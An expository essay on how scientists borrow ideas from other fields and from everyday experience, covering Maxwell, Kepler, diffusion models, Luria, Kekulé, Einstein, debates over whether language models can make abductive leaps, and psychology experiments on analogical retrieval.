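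The fluid worked for steady forces, but it could not explain how a changing magnetic force produces an electric current. In papers of 1861 and 1862, Maxwell proposed a mechanical model in which tiny cells spin around the lines of magnetic force. Spinning makes each cell bulge at the middle and shorten along its axis, as the spinning earth does slightly, so the lines pull lengthwise and push sideways. That accounts for the attraction between magnets. But neighbouring cells that spin in the same direction would rub against each other, since their touching surfaces move in opposite directions. Engineers solve this problem by putting an idle wheel between two gears, and Maxwell similarly put a layer of small particles between his cells. In this model, an electric current is a flow of these particles. When the spin of the cells changes, they push the particles along, which is how a changing magnetic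 force drives a current.

Maxwell then made the cells elastic. An electric force could now shift the particles slightly even in an insulator, where no steady current flows, and a changing shift would act as a brief current. Physicists call this the displacement current, and *'…a paper …I hold to be great guns'* (Longair, 2015) dates its introduction to these papers. An elastic material can also carry waves. Maxwell used other people's electrical measurements to calculate that waves in his medium would travel at about 310,700 kilometres per second. The best measurement of the speed of light available to him was about 314,900, little more than 1% higher, and he concluded that light consists of waves in the same medium.

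Maxwell regarded the particles as a temporary device, and in 1865 he published the theory without the cells or the wheels. He kept the principle that energy resides in the space around charged and magnetic bodies, together with equations for how the electric and magnetic quantities affect one another. In the notation that physicists adopted later, the equation containing the displacement current is

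$$\nabla \times \mathbf{H} = \mathbf{J} + \frac{\partial \mathbf{D}}{\partial t}$$

The left-hand side of the equation describes how the magnetic field $\mathbf{H}$ curls around a point. On the right-hand side, $\mathbf{J}$ is the ordinary current and the other term is the rate at which the electric displacement $\mathbf{D}$ changes. A student can use the equation without having heard of the spinning cells.

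Maxwell noted in 1856 that heat passes between neighbouring parts of a material, whereas physicists thought of attraction as acting directly between distant bodies. The mathematics was the same, so he could ignore the difference. It became important later, because his mature theory says that electric and magnetic effects pass through the space between bodies, as heat passes through a metal bar.

Maxwell's papers clearly show that he used these models. He derived the displacement current from the elastic cells, so the mechanical analogy contributed a term to the theory as well as a way of explaining it. In 1867 the Danish physicist Ludvig Lorenz connected light with electricity without a mechanical medium, using equations for currents whose effects take time to travel.

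### Kepler's force and Kepler's ellipse

Johannes Kepler used an analogy with light to explain why planets farther from the Sun move more slowly. In his *New Astronomy* of 1609, he proposed that a force that moves the planets flows out of the Sun much as light does. Light weakens with distance from its source, so the force could too. Light also crosses a great distance and has a visible effect only where it strikes something, which made a force that did the same easier to believe in. Kepler added that the Sun turns on its axis and the force turns with it, sweeping the planets around.

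Kepler's analogy between light and the force that moves the planets led to one correct prediction, that the Sun rotates. Observers of sunspots confirmed this within a few years, although the rotation takes about 25 days and Kepler had guessed about three. He also looked for weak points in the analogy. For example, a planet that passes in front of another blocks the Sun's light but evidently doesn't stop the other planet moving, so the force could not simply be light.

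Comparing the Sun's force to light misled Kepler about what the force does. Like most people of his time, he believed that a body stops unless something keeps pushing it, and he thought rays sweeping around with the Sun provided the push. Newton later showed that a planet needs no push along its path, only a pull towards the Sun. Kepler also needed a force that halves when the distance doubles, but light falls to a quarter, as he had explained in his 1604 book on optics. He eventually decided that the force spreads out only in the plane of the planets' orbits rather than in every direction. In 1645 the French astronomer Ismaël Boulliau objected that a force like light ought to weaken like light, though he did not believe that the Sun exerted one. Gravity does fall to a quarter when the distance doubles, so Kepler had dropped the part of his analogy that would have been correct for gravity.

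Kepler published all this reasoning himself, including the objections, so the borrowing is easy to document. But the source was not remote for him, because he was an astronomer who had written a major work on optics, and nobody needed to supply it to him.

Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses makes a good contrast, because he relied mainly on geometry and observation, the ordinary tools of astronomy. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Terence Tao*), the mathematician Terence Tao described the work as an extraordinary feat of data analysis. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had spent decades measuring the positions of the planets, about ten times as precisely as anyone before him. At one stage Kepler had a theory of Mars built from circles that missed some of Brahe's positions by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. He could have ignored the error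 if he had been using older, less precise observations. But he trusted Brahe's, so he gave up the theory and eventually arrived at the ellipse, a curve that the ancient Greeks had already studied.

Kepler's ideas about force played a part in his work on how a planet's speed varies, so the contrast is clearest in his work on the shape of the orbit. For that work, he needed better data from someone else in his own field, astronomy.

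### Thermodynamics and diffusion models

Diffusion models, which are behind many of the programs that make pictures from written descriptions, are a well-documented modern case. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) introduced them in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. The title names the field of physics the researchers drew on, which deals with systems that are still changing, such as a drop of ink spreading through water.

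The method destroys an image gradually and trains a neural network to undo the damage. At every step a program shrinks each pixel's value $x$ slightly towards zero and adds a little random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_{t} = \sqrt{1-\beta}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta}\;\varepsilon$$

If $\beta$ is 0.01, less than 1% of the original value remains after a thousand steps, and the picture has become random noise. The network learns to estimate what each image looked like one step earlier. Once trained, it can start from fresh noise and work backwards to a new picture.

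Running the process backwards is feasible because the steps are small. A mathematical result from 1949 shows that a small reverse step has the same form as the forward one. If the noise follows a bell curve, the network only has to estimate the centre and spread of another bell curve at each step. It repeats this easy task a thousand times instead of describing all possible images at once.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Pollination Retrieval*, use the 2015 paper as their example of an idea that moved between fields. They identify its source as a 1997 paper by the physicist Christopher Jarzynski about driving a system from one equilibrium state to another. They match the collection of real images to the first state and the static to the last, on the grounds that in each case a process converts one into the other. An automatic classifier had put one paper under a topic in statistics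 and the other under a topic in thermodynamics.

The topics were closer than their labels suggest. Jarzynski's result concerns the work $W$ that someone does in driving the system, averaged over many runs:

$$\left\langle e^{-W/k_BT} \right\rangle = e^{-\Delta F/k_BT} = \frac{Z_1}{Z_0}$$

Here $T$ is temperature, $k_B$ is a constant and $\Delta F$ is the difference in free energy between the two states. $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ are the totals we divide by to make the probabilities in each state add up to one. Statisticians also need ratios of such totals. A method called annealed importance sampling finds them by changing one distribution into another in small steps and averaging a number calculated from each run. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues note that Jarzynski's equality was already known in machine learning as annealed importance sampling, and *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*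 (2026), a review, describes the close connection between the two subjects. A researcher could therefore have come across much of the borrowed mathematics without reading a physics journal.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein earned his doctorate at a centre for theoretical neuroscience, according to a biography from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023) reports that nonequilibrium thermodynamics was a side interest of his while he worked on programs that generate images. He already had the distant knowledge because he had followed an interest outside his main job.

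In 2019 Yang Song, then a doctoral student at Stanford, developed a method closely related to diffusion models without having heard of them. He trained a network to estimate which small changes would make a noisy image more probable, and learned of the connection only when Sohl-Dickstein emailed him. Song still used an idea from physics. He generated images with a procedure named after Paul Langevin, who described the random motion of particles in 1908, but by 2019 that procedure was a standard tool of machine learning. The episode is good evidence that nobody needed to borrow from thermodynamics in 2015, but weaker evidence that the field could have done without physics altogether.

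### Why famous cases mislead

Few people were excited by the 2015 paper when it appeared, because rival methods made better pictures. In 2020 Jonathan Ho and his colleagues improved the model, partly with Song's ideas, and it became famous. If they had worked on something else, few people would now cite the paper as a successful case of borrowing from physics, though Sohl-Dickstein's reasoning would have been just as good.

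Historians see the successes far more often than the failures. Kepler's nest of geometrical solids was off by around 10% when he checked it against Brahe's data, and Tao suspects that many of his other attempts never reached print. Kepler published his third law in the middle of a book that compared the planets' motions to musical harmonies, so a writer could credit the law to either astronomical data or music.

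Even a rule that seems to have succeeded may later fail. In the 18th century the astronomer Johann Bode promoted a formula for the planets' distances from the Sun. It placed the next planet beyond Saturn at 19.6 times the earth's distance, and astronomers found Uranus at 19.2. They then found Ceres in a gap between Mars and Jupiter. The formula placed the next planet after Uranus at 38.8, but Neptune, discovered in 1846, was at 30. A historian writing in 1845 would have had good reason to count Bode's formula as a great discovery.

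To learn how well distant ideas work, one would have to count attempts as well as discoveries. Suppose that 50 celebrated discoveries used a distant source and 50 used a near one. If scientists tried 5,000 distant ideas and 500 near ones, a near idea was ten times as likely to succeed. If those numbers of attempts were swapped, a distant idea was ten times as likely to succeed. No collection of famous stories contains these counts, so statistical studies are needed to estimate how often each kind of idea succeeds.

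Hindsight also makes a discovery look easier than it was. *Do It Like Darwin* treats the pieces of natural selection as already available in 1838 and needing only to be combined. One reader replied that the evidence available before Darwin might have fitted other theories equally well. Darwin's notebook from that summer supports the reader's point. It mixes facts about breeding with a blind horse that remembered a turning, a lost cow that walked home, and his hairdresser's belief that black hair is the strongest. Nothing on those pages shows which observations would turn out to matter.

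These cases establish that scientists borrow from other subjects and that the borrowing can shape what they find. The dated notebook entry and Maxwell's elastic cells are good evidence of this. It can remain unclear whether the borrowing was necessary, even when two people make the same discovery. Darwin and Wallace both used Malthus, perhaps because natural selection was very hard to find without him, or perhaps only because they were English naturalists of the same period who had read the same famous book.

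## Historical discoveries that began in everyday experience

### Luria's slot machine

In early 1943 Salvador Luria, a biologist at Indiana University, was trying to find out how bacteria become resistant to viruses. When he spread millions of bacteria on a plate with a virus that kills them, nearly all died, but a few survived and grew into resistant colonies. Contact with the virus might have made those few resistant, or they might have mutated by chance before they were exposed to it. Either way a few would survive, so a single plate could not show which explanation was right.

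In his 1984 autobiography, Luria recalled watching a colleague play a slot machine at a faculty dance. After the colleague lost repeatedly and then hit the jackpot, Luria began to think about how unevenly the machine paid out. He realized that his two explanations predict different amounts of variation between separate cultures of bacteria.

Suppose first that the virus induces resistance. Each of $N$ bacteria then has the same small chance $p$ of becoming resistant on contact. The mean number of survivors in a culture, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), are

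$$\text{mean} = Np, \qquad \text{variance} = Np(1-p) \approx Np$$

The variance is close to the mean, so the counts are fairly similar. Now suppose resistance comes from earlier mutations. Bacteria multiply by dividing in two, and a mutant passes its resistance to its descendants, so a mutation just before the virus arrives leaves one resistant bacterium, while a mutation four divisions earlier leaves $2^4 = 16$. The table gives made-up counts for ten cultures under each explanation.

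| Explanation | Resistant bacteria in each culture | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induced by the virus | 2, 1, 3, 2, 0, 5, 2, 1, 1, 3 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Earlier mutation | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 16, 0, 2, 0, 1 | 2 | 22.2 |

The means are the same, so averages alone would not distinguish the rows. The variance is large in the second row because one culture had an early mutation. Early mutations are rare because there are few bacteria to mutate, but each leaves many descendants. Going back one generation halves the number of bacteria and doubles the number of descendants each mutant leaves, so every generation contributes the same number of resistant bacteria on average. Those from early generations are concentrated in a few cultures, which raises the variance.

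Luria grew many small cultures separately and counted the survivors in each. In one experiment, eleven of the twenty cultures had no resistant bacteria, while one had 64 and another had 107. The mean was about 11 and the variance about 700. As a check, he took ten samples from a single large culture. Their counts ranged only from 13 to 26, so his counting method was not causing the variation. Max Delbrück, a physicist who had moved into biology, worked out the mathematical theory, and they published the work together in 1943.

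The experiment is sound whatever prompted it, but the evidence that the slot machine prompted it is a recollection from four decades later. Anyone who has read about gambling knows that slot machines usually pay nothing and occasionally pay a lot, and a statistician could have reached the same idea without them. Luria connected this idea to bacteria when others had not, so the hard step was retrieving it.

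### Burrs and a snake

The Swiss engineer George de Mestral came back from a hike in 1941 with burrs stuck to his dog's fur. He put them under a microscope and saw tiny hooks that caught on loops, which gave him the idea for Velcro. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) tell this story in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*. They also mention that designers of incubators for newborn babies borrowed ways of regulating temperature from poultry brooders.

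Country people had known for thousands of years that burrs stick to animals. De Mestral learned about the hooks because he had burrs in front of him and looked at them. A botanist could have told him about the hooks, if he had thought to ask one. He then needed more than ten years to turn the idea into a fastener that factories could make. Velcro is an invention and doesn't explain anything about nature, but it is a better example than the slot machine of someone getting a useful fact directly from the world.

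The most famous story of this kind, and one of the least reliable, is August Kekulé's account of how he arrived at the structure of benzene. In 1865 the German chemist proposed that benzene's six carbon atoms form a ring. Chemists already thought that carbon atoms joined in chains, so the new step was to join the ends. At a celebration in 1890, Kekulé said that he had been dozing by the fire in Ghent when he saw rows of atoms twisting like snakes, and one seized its own tail.

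Kekulé was speaking 25 years after the paper and nearly 30 years after the dream. In the 1980s the chemist John Wotiz and the translator Susanna Rudofsky argued that he had made the story up, perhaps to avoid sharing credit with chemists who had drawn ring-like formulas before him. The historian Alan Rocke defended Kekulé, partly because a comic journal published in 1886 shows monkeys linking up into a ring, which may be a joke about a story Kekulé was already telling his friends. Even if he had the dream, he had been working on chains of carbon atoms for years, and the snake may only have been how he pictured a conclusion he was close to reaching anyway. The story is therefore weak evidence that discoveries in chemistry depend on knowledge of everyday things such as snakes.

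### Einstein's falling observer and Grossmann's geometry

Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, is a better-documented case. His special theory of 1905 covered only observers moving at constant speed in a straight line. In 1907 he was writing a review of it and wanted to include acceleration. It then occurred to him that a person falling freely from a roof feels no gravity, which he later called the happiest thought of his life.

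The idea depends on a fact that Galileo and Newton knew. A body's inertial mass $m_i$ measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass $m_g$ measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. For a falling body,

$$m_i\, a = m_g\, g$$

so if the two masses are equal, the acceleration $a$ equals $g$ for every body, heavy or light. A hammer that the falling man lets go of falls beside him, and to him it seems to float. In the same way, a physicist in a sealed box that is accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects "fall" to the floor together, just as they do on earth. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, acceleration and gravity have the same effects. This is the equivalence principle. It led him to predict that gravity bends light and slows clocks.

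Einstein's 1907 review contains the equivalence principle, so the principle's date is certain, but his account of the falling man comes from years later. Everyday experience contributed less than that story suggests, since nobody in 1907 had floated for more than a moment or travelled through empty space in a box. Einstein combined what everyone knows about falling with the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which physicists had confirmed to one part in a billion.

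He could not build the theory from this idea alone. By 1912 he had realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which he did not know well, so he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, describes what followed. Grossmann found the right object, the Riemann curvature tensor, and the two men came very close to the final equations. They then rejected them, because they wrongly concluded that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak and unchanging. The mistake was in what they had assumed about such fields, and it cost Einstein two years. In November 1915 he presented four papers in four weeks, ending with

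$$R_{ik} - \tfrac{1}{2}\, g_{ik} R = -\kappa\, T_{ik}$$

The left-hand side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right-hand side describes the matter and energy that cause it.

Einstein supplied the intuition and Grossmann the geometry. Einstein did not need to know the geometry in advance, but he did have to recognise that he needed the mathematics of curvature and know whom to ask. Luria and Delbrück divided their work in a similar way. In both cases, someone had to put the everyday idea into mathematics before it was useful.

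### Zahavy's argument

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses Einstein's discovery to argue that language models cannot make discoveries of this kind. He starts from the American philosopher Charles Peirce's three kinds of inference, each of which connects a general rule, a particular case and a result.

| Inference | Start with | Infer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result | Wet matches don't light, and this match is wet, so it won't light. |
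| Induction | Cases and results | Rule | Every wet match so far has failed to light, so wet matches don't light. |
| Abduction | Rule and surprising result | Case, or a new rule | Wet matches don't light, and this one didn't, so perhaps it is wet. |

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, and he tries to show that neither kind of reasoning could have produced general relativity.

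Induction requires errors to correct. Training reduces the gap between a network's predictions and the data, and in 1907 Newton's law of gravity left almost no gap to reduce. The one known discrepancy was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers explained by supposing that an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, was pulling on it. A system built to find the simplest description of the data would probably have added Vulcan too, because curved space makes the theory more complicated before it makes it simpler. Most of the measurements that confirmed general relativity came after the theory.

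Even plentiful data may not lead a network to the right law. Zahavy cites a 2025 study in which Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law. The model learned something, but it produced a different law of gravity for each planetary system, and all of them were wrong (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*).

Deduction works out what follows from a theory's starting assumptions, so it can't supply them. Zahavy concedes that an AI searching the literature for contradictions could have noticed that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at a distance, conflicted with the new theory of electromagnetism. He also thinks that a modern model, given Einstein's assumptions of 1915, could plausibly derive the rest, and that it could have found the mistake of 1913 by dropping assumptions in turn.

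Zahavy attributes the equivalence principle to abduction in two stages. Einstein first imagined what a person in a falling or accelerating box would feel, then looked for the best explanation of that imagined observation. Since the imagined feeling of acceleration was the same as the remembered feeling of weight, he inferred that the two were the same phenomenon. A model trained on text has never felt acceleration or weight. According to Zahavy, it handles the language of physics without access to what the words refer to, and is "structurally incapable" of this abduction.

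Zahavy's remedy is a world model, a network that simulates an environment and lets a user act in it. He does not think a program that only generates videos is enough, because it may show an apple falling only since apples usually fall in its training videos. To repeat Einstein's thought experiment, a machine would need to be able to cut the lift's cable and see what happens. He limits this proposal to the physical sciences and expects mathematics to need a different kind of simulation.

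His case against induction has merit, but he weakens it by conceding that two well-supported theories contradicted each other even though the data contained almost no error. A machine can look for contradictions as well as for bad predictions. Proposing the planet Vulcan was also abduction, since astronomers inferred an unseen cause from a surprising result, as they had when they found Neptune. Abduction alone therefore doesn't account for Einstein's achievement, which was choosing to change the law of gravity when others were adding another planet.

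### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Zahavy's argument is about sensations, but tacit knowledge is a separate reason to doubt that text is enough. The Hungarian-born chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used this term for what people know but cannot put into words. For example, a cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers in that direction. Polanyi worked out that, for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner stay upright.

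The sociologist Harry Collins found that physicists rely on tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian laboratory had already built and described in print. No team that he studied succeeded by using written sources alone. Every team that got a laser working had been in contact with people who already had one, and some teams with such contact still failed. The successful builders did not know that some details were important, such as keeping certain wires short, so they could not have reported them in a paper.

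Collins's evidence strongly supports the need for tacit knowledge in building apparatus, but it has much less bearing on where ideas come from. Luria and de Mestral used facts that someone could learn by reading, namely that slot machines pay out rarely but heavily and that burrs have hooks. Tacit knowledge may matter more in judging which ideas are promising, a skill scientists often learn by working beside someone who has it. It matters most in doing physical experiments, as opposed to thinking of them.

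### Whether the leap needs a body

People have written a great deal about everyday life, including how it feels when a lift starts to move. A language model has been trained on far more descriptions of falling than Einstein read. These descriptions leave out what people find too obvious to mention, but many models now also take in photographs and video, which record some of it. Zahavy would answer that a recording is not an experience one can act on. But it isn't clear that Einstein had more to go on, since he had never fallen off a roof or ridden in an accelerating box in space and reasoned about what would happen in both cases.

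Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, reply to Zahavy with a different discovery. In 1900 the German physicist Max Planck was trying to explain how much heat radiation a hot body gives off at each frequency. He got the right answer by assuming that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts,

$$E = h\nu$$

where $\nu$ is the frequency and $h$ a new constant of nature. This began quantum theory, and it involved no imagined sensation of any kind. Planck borrowed his method of counting these amounts from Ludwig Boltzmann's theory of gases.

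In October 1900, Planck found a formula that fitted new measurements he had just received from colleagues in Berlin, some weeks before he found a justification for it. Balani and Panda say instead that he was reacting to a classical law that predicted infinite energy, and that he had no data that pointed to his answer. Many historians of physics reject that version. Induction from data mattered more than Balani and Panda allow, but their example still counts against Zahavy, because bodily experience plays no part in either version.

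They then propose their own missing ingredient, which is physical consequences for being wrong. A scientist suffers consequences for holding on to a false theory, while a language model's weights stay fixed as it answers, so an error never affects it or forces it to give up a rule. It is less clear why the consequences have to be physical. A program that rejects any theory with an infinite prediction, and makes the model try again, also forces the model to give up rules.

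They also report two other replies. A writer named Zheng-Xin notes that the American physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum theory and treating gravity as the effect of a massless particle. The falling observer was therefore not strictly necessary. But Feynman used physics that did not exist in 1915, and he knew which equations he was aiming for. Farmer replies that some abductions consist in recognising that two separately developed ideas are the same, as when Einstein equated the two kinds of mass, and that a diagram can be enough to prompt this.

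*Do It Like Darwin* is also partly a reply to Zahavy, since its claim about natural selection suggests that a model without a body could make such a discovery from published data. One reader doubted the example and thought Einstein was a better one. The author hesitated because Einstein relied on thought experiments rather than data from another field. Yet Zahavy's own account of the history supports the reader on the main point, because if Einstein needed no new measurements to arrive at the equivalence principle, a machine would not need a laboratory to do so.

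### Tests of abduction

Researchers have tested whether language models can find explanations, though on much smaller problems than gravity. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), most earlier studies found that people did better than models. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey, concludes that this ability "remains at an early stage". Much of this work tested models that newer ones have since surpassed.

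In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) ran a test that comes close to Zahavy's question, because the answer is a change in the rules. They gave models a formal system, such as a simple mathematical language for describing computation, and a second version whose rules they might have altered. The models had to identify which rules, if any, had changed. They often detected a difference but had trouble identifying the altered rule. When several changes interacted, they often found only some of them. In preliminary results, allowing more reasoning helped only a little.

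*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 27 sets of problems. In one set, the model reads the beginning and end of a short everyday story and chooses the likelier explanation of what happened in between. The four larger models were right between 88% and 94% of the time, which is direct evidence that models can use second-hand knowledge of ordinary life to explain events. Producing an explanation without being given options was harder. GPT-5.6-Luna, one of the larger models, correctly diagnosed 62% of one set of medical cases, or 66% when it wrote out its reasoning.

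In their most relevant test, the models had to name the group behind a cyberattack as evidence arrived in four to six batches, and they rarely gave up their first guess. A scientist who did the same would have kept looking for Vulcan. However, Salimi and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning for this task as far as they could, and they did not test the strongest models of late 2026. The result is a reason to test stronger models for the same habit, but it doesn't prove that they have it.

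### The 1911 test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis suggested a more direct test, which is to train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. 虎嗅网's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026) discusses a version with a 1901 cutoff and special relativity as the goal, and predicts that the model would fail because it would evaluate every new idea by the old theories it had learned from.

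By 1911 Einstein had already published the equivalence principle and used it to predict that the sun bends starlight. The geometry that Grossmann later found for him was also in print. The training text of a model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore include the leap that Zahavy thinks the model could not make. The model would still have to connect the principle to curved space and find the equations, as Einstein and Grossmann did next. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would test retrieval and mathematics more than physical intuition. A test of the leap itself would need text that stops before 1907.

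The test needs a model whose training text stops at the cutoff date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that a modern model asked to act as if its knowledge ended earlier still uses what it learned about later events. Several groups have built such models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with a cutoff of 1913. They also restricted its later training to vocabulary from historical documents, to keep modern ideas out.

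The researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then gave it descriptions of puzzling physics observations, such as light knocking electrons out of metal, along with Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. According to 张, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and imitated the phrasing of old physics books without connecting the observations. It failed even though Hla had done the first of Zahavy's two stages for it by supplying the thought experiment.

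A small model's failure is weak evidence of what a large one could do. *Introducing talkie* describes one of the largest of these period models, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Leading models learn from trillions of tokens. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a model on that scale, so a fair test may have to wait for methods that need less text. Success would also be hard to interpret, because later text can get into the training data when libraries misdate documents or digital copies include newer material. Talkie's makers found that their model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

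## Experiments and laboratory observation of how people use analogies

Luria and Kekulé described the origins of their ideas decades later, when nobody could check their accounts. Psychologists can avoid this problem by giving people a useful analogy and seeing whether they use it, or by recording scientists at work.

### The tumour and the fortress

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) used a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has a stomach tumour that no surgeon can remove. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The best answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so they add up to a strong dose only where they meet.

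Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads lead to it from all sides, but the dictator inside has laid mines on them that a large force would set off. The general splits his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, and they all arrive together. The tumour corresponds to the fortress and the rays to the army.

The table gives the share of students who proposed converging rays in three of the experiments.

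| What the students had | Number of students | Share who proposed converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 50 | 8% |
| The fortress story in front of them, and a hint to use it | 47 | 76% |
| Three memorised stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Three memorised stories, and a hint | 12 | 92% |
| The fortress story memorised, before any hint | 37 | 43% |
| The same 37 students, after a hint | 37 | 76% |

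The students with three stories believed they were in a memory experiment, and only one of the stories was useful. Students given the hint learned that one of the stories might help, but not which one or how. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, so the students without a hint had the knowledge they needed but failed to think of it.

A rough calculation separates the two steps. Suppose a student has to retrieve the story, with probability $r$, and then map it onto the tumour, with probability $m$. The hint makes retrieval almost certain, so

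$$m \approx 0.92, \qquad r\,m \approx 0.20, \qquad r \approx \frac{0.20}{0.92} \approx 0.22$$

On these figures, about nine students in ten could map the story but only two in ten retrieved it. Even two in ten may be too high, because two of the three who succeeded without a hint said they had not considered using the stories. The groups were very small, but the effect of the hint is robust, and Bauernschmidt replicated it in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

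Novick and Holyoak (1991) found that students who had correctly matched the parts of two mathematical word problems could still fail, because they had trouble adapting the old procedure to the new numbers. Einstein had a similar difficulty on a much larger scale when he knew he needed curved space but could not yet get the equations right.

Analogies can also hinder problem solving. Gick and Holyoak gave some students a version of the fortress story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight out of ten then proposed cutting or tunnelling through to the tumour, although the problem rules out operating. In another experiment, students who read the original story offered about half as many other ideas as students who read no story. Giving people an analogy can therefore keep them from thinking of alternatives, including better ones if the analogy is bad.

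### What brings an old case to mind

In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) investigated which kinds of similarity prompt people to remember something. Students read 32 short stories, and about a week later they read new ones and wrote down any old story that came to mind. In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. She gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

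Some students later read a story with Karla's plot but no bird or hunter. A small country is attacked by a neighbour whose missiles are badly aimed. The country offers to sell the neighbour its computers, and the neighbour promises not to attack again. Others read a story with a bird and a hunter but a different plot. An eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise of safety, and he then shoots her with a bolt fitted with them. A separate group of students rated how soundly each story matched Karla's, meaning how well someone could predict one story from the other.

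| What the new story shared with the old one | Old stories recalled | Soundness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, events and plot | 56% | 4.41 |
| Characters and events | 53% | 2.70 |
| Events and plot | 12% | 4.16 |
| Events only | 9% | 2.58 |

Students clearly preferred stories with matching plots when they had both stories in front of them, but from memory they mostly recalled stories with matching characters. The gap in recall was smaller in an earlier experiment, where students recalled 44% of the analogies and 78% of the surface matches. Gentner and her colleagues also tested whether students had failed to take in the plots. Students could tell possible matches apart by plot when given a choice, so they had the plots in memory.

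Their explanation is that retrieval has two stages. A quick, crude search first picks out memories with similar contents, and a slower comparison then checks those few for matching structure. If that is right, the first stage usually filters out a good far analogy before the thinker can recognise how good it is.

The same thing happens with scientific material. *The role of surface and structural similarities in the retrieval of realistic perceptual events* cites an experiment in which people read that melting ice raises temperatures, which melts more ice. The passage reminded them more often of otherwise unrelated passages about the environment than of passages describing the same kind of feedback loop in another subject.

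People evidently seldom use even a familiar, interesting story to solve a problem that resembles it only in plot. In 2015, Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino tested the objection that people have no reason to care about a story they read in a laboratory. They chose popular films that their subjects had seen many times and posed problems that a film's plot could help to solve. *Analogy Generation in Science Experts and Novices* (Goldwater, Gentner and colleagues, 2021) reports that subjects used the film in 70% of trials when the problem also resembled it on the surface, but in only 15% when the two shared only a plot.

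Some forms of learning help people retrieve analogies. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, had people read two stories with the same solution and describe what they had in common. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) extended this work and found that the better people described the shared principle, the more often they applied it to a new problem. Comparing examples is the best-established remedy for poor retrieval, as Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) note, but it requires someone to put the examples side by side. More recently, *Bridging the "retrieval gap"* presents evidence that people recall unlike events better when both belong to a familiar category defined by relations.

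### What experts retrieve

If knowing a principle well helps people retrieve cases of it, experts should be good at retrieving cases in their own fields. Goldwater and colleagues tested this by asking people to complete the sentence "A balloon floating is like ___ because ___". A helium balloon rises because it is less dense than the air around it, and geoscientists constantly use the same principle to explain how rock moves inside the earth. A good answer was hot water in a cold sea, which also rises because it is less dense. Weaker answers included a kite, because both are in the air, and one person suggested a mother taking her child to college, because she has to let go.

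A second question, about catching a cold, was unrelated to geology. Half the participants were also told to look for a shared cause. The table shows how many gave a correct causal analogy for the balloon question, or any analogy based on a shared cause for the cold question.

| Group | Balloon, unprompted | Balloon, prompted | Cold, unprompted | Cold, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert geoscientists | 79% | 79% | 8% | 55% |
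| Less experienced geoscientists | 48% | 54% | 13% | 51% |
| Expert vision scientists | 4% | 71% | 18% | 86% |
| People without science degrees | 3% | 16% | 8% | 36% |

Most of the vision scientists evidently understood why balloons float, since 71% gave a correct causal analogy when prompted. But only one of the 28 who received no prompt gave one. The expert geoscientists did not need the prompt for the balloon, yet without it they did no better on the cold than people without science degrees. Goldwater and colleagues conclude that experts habitually store events in terms of their field's main principles, so a new event that fits one of those principles reminds them of earlier events that fit it. A film fan who has watched *Jurassic Park* five times does not habitually interpret events in terms of its plot.

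The geoscientists filled in their answers at a geology conference, which must have had them already thinking about geology. This may explain part of the experts' lead over the vision scientists, who filled in an online survey with slightly different instructions, but it cannot explain why the experts did so much better than the less experienced geoscientists at the same conference.

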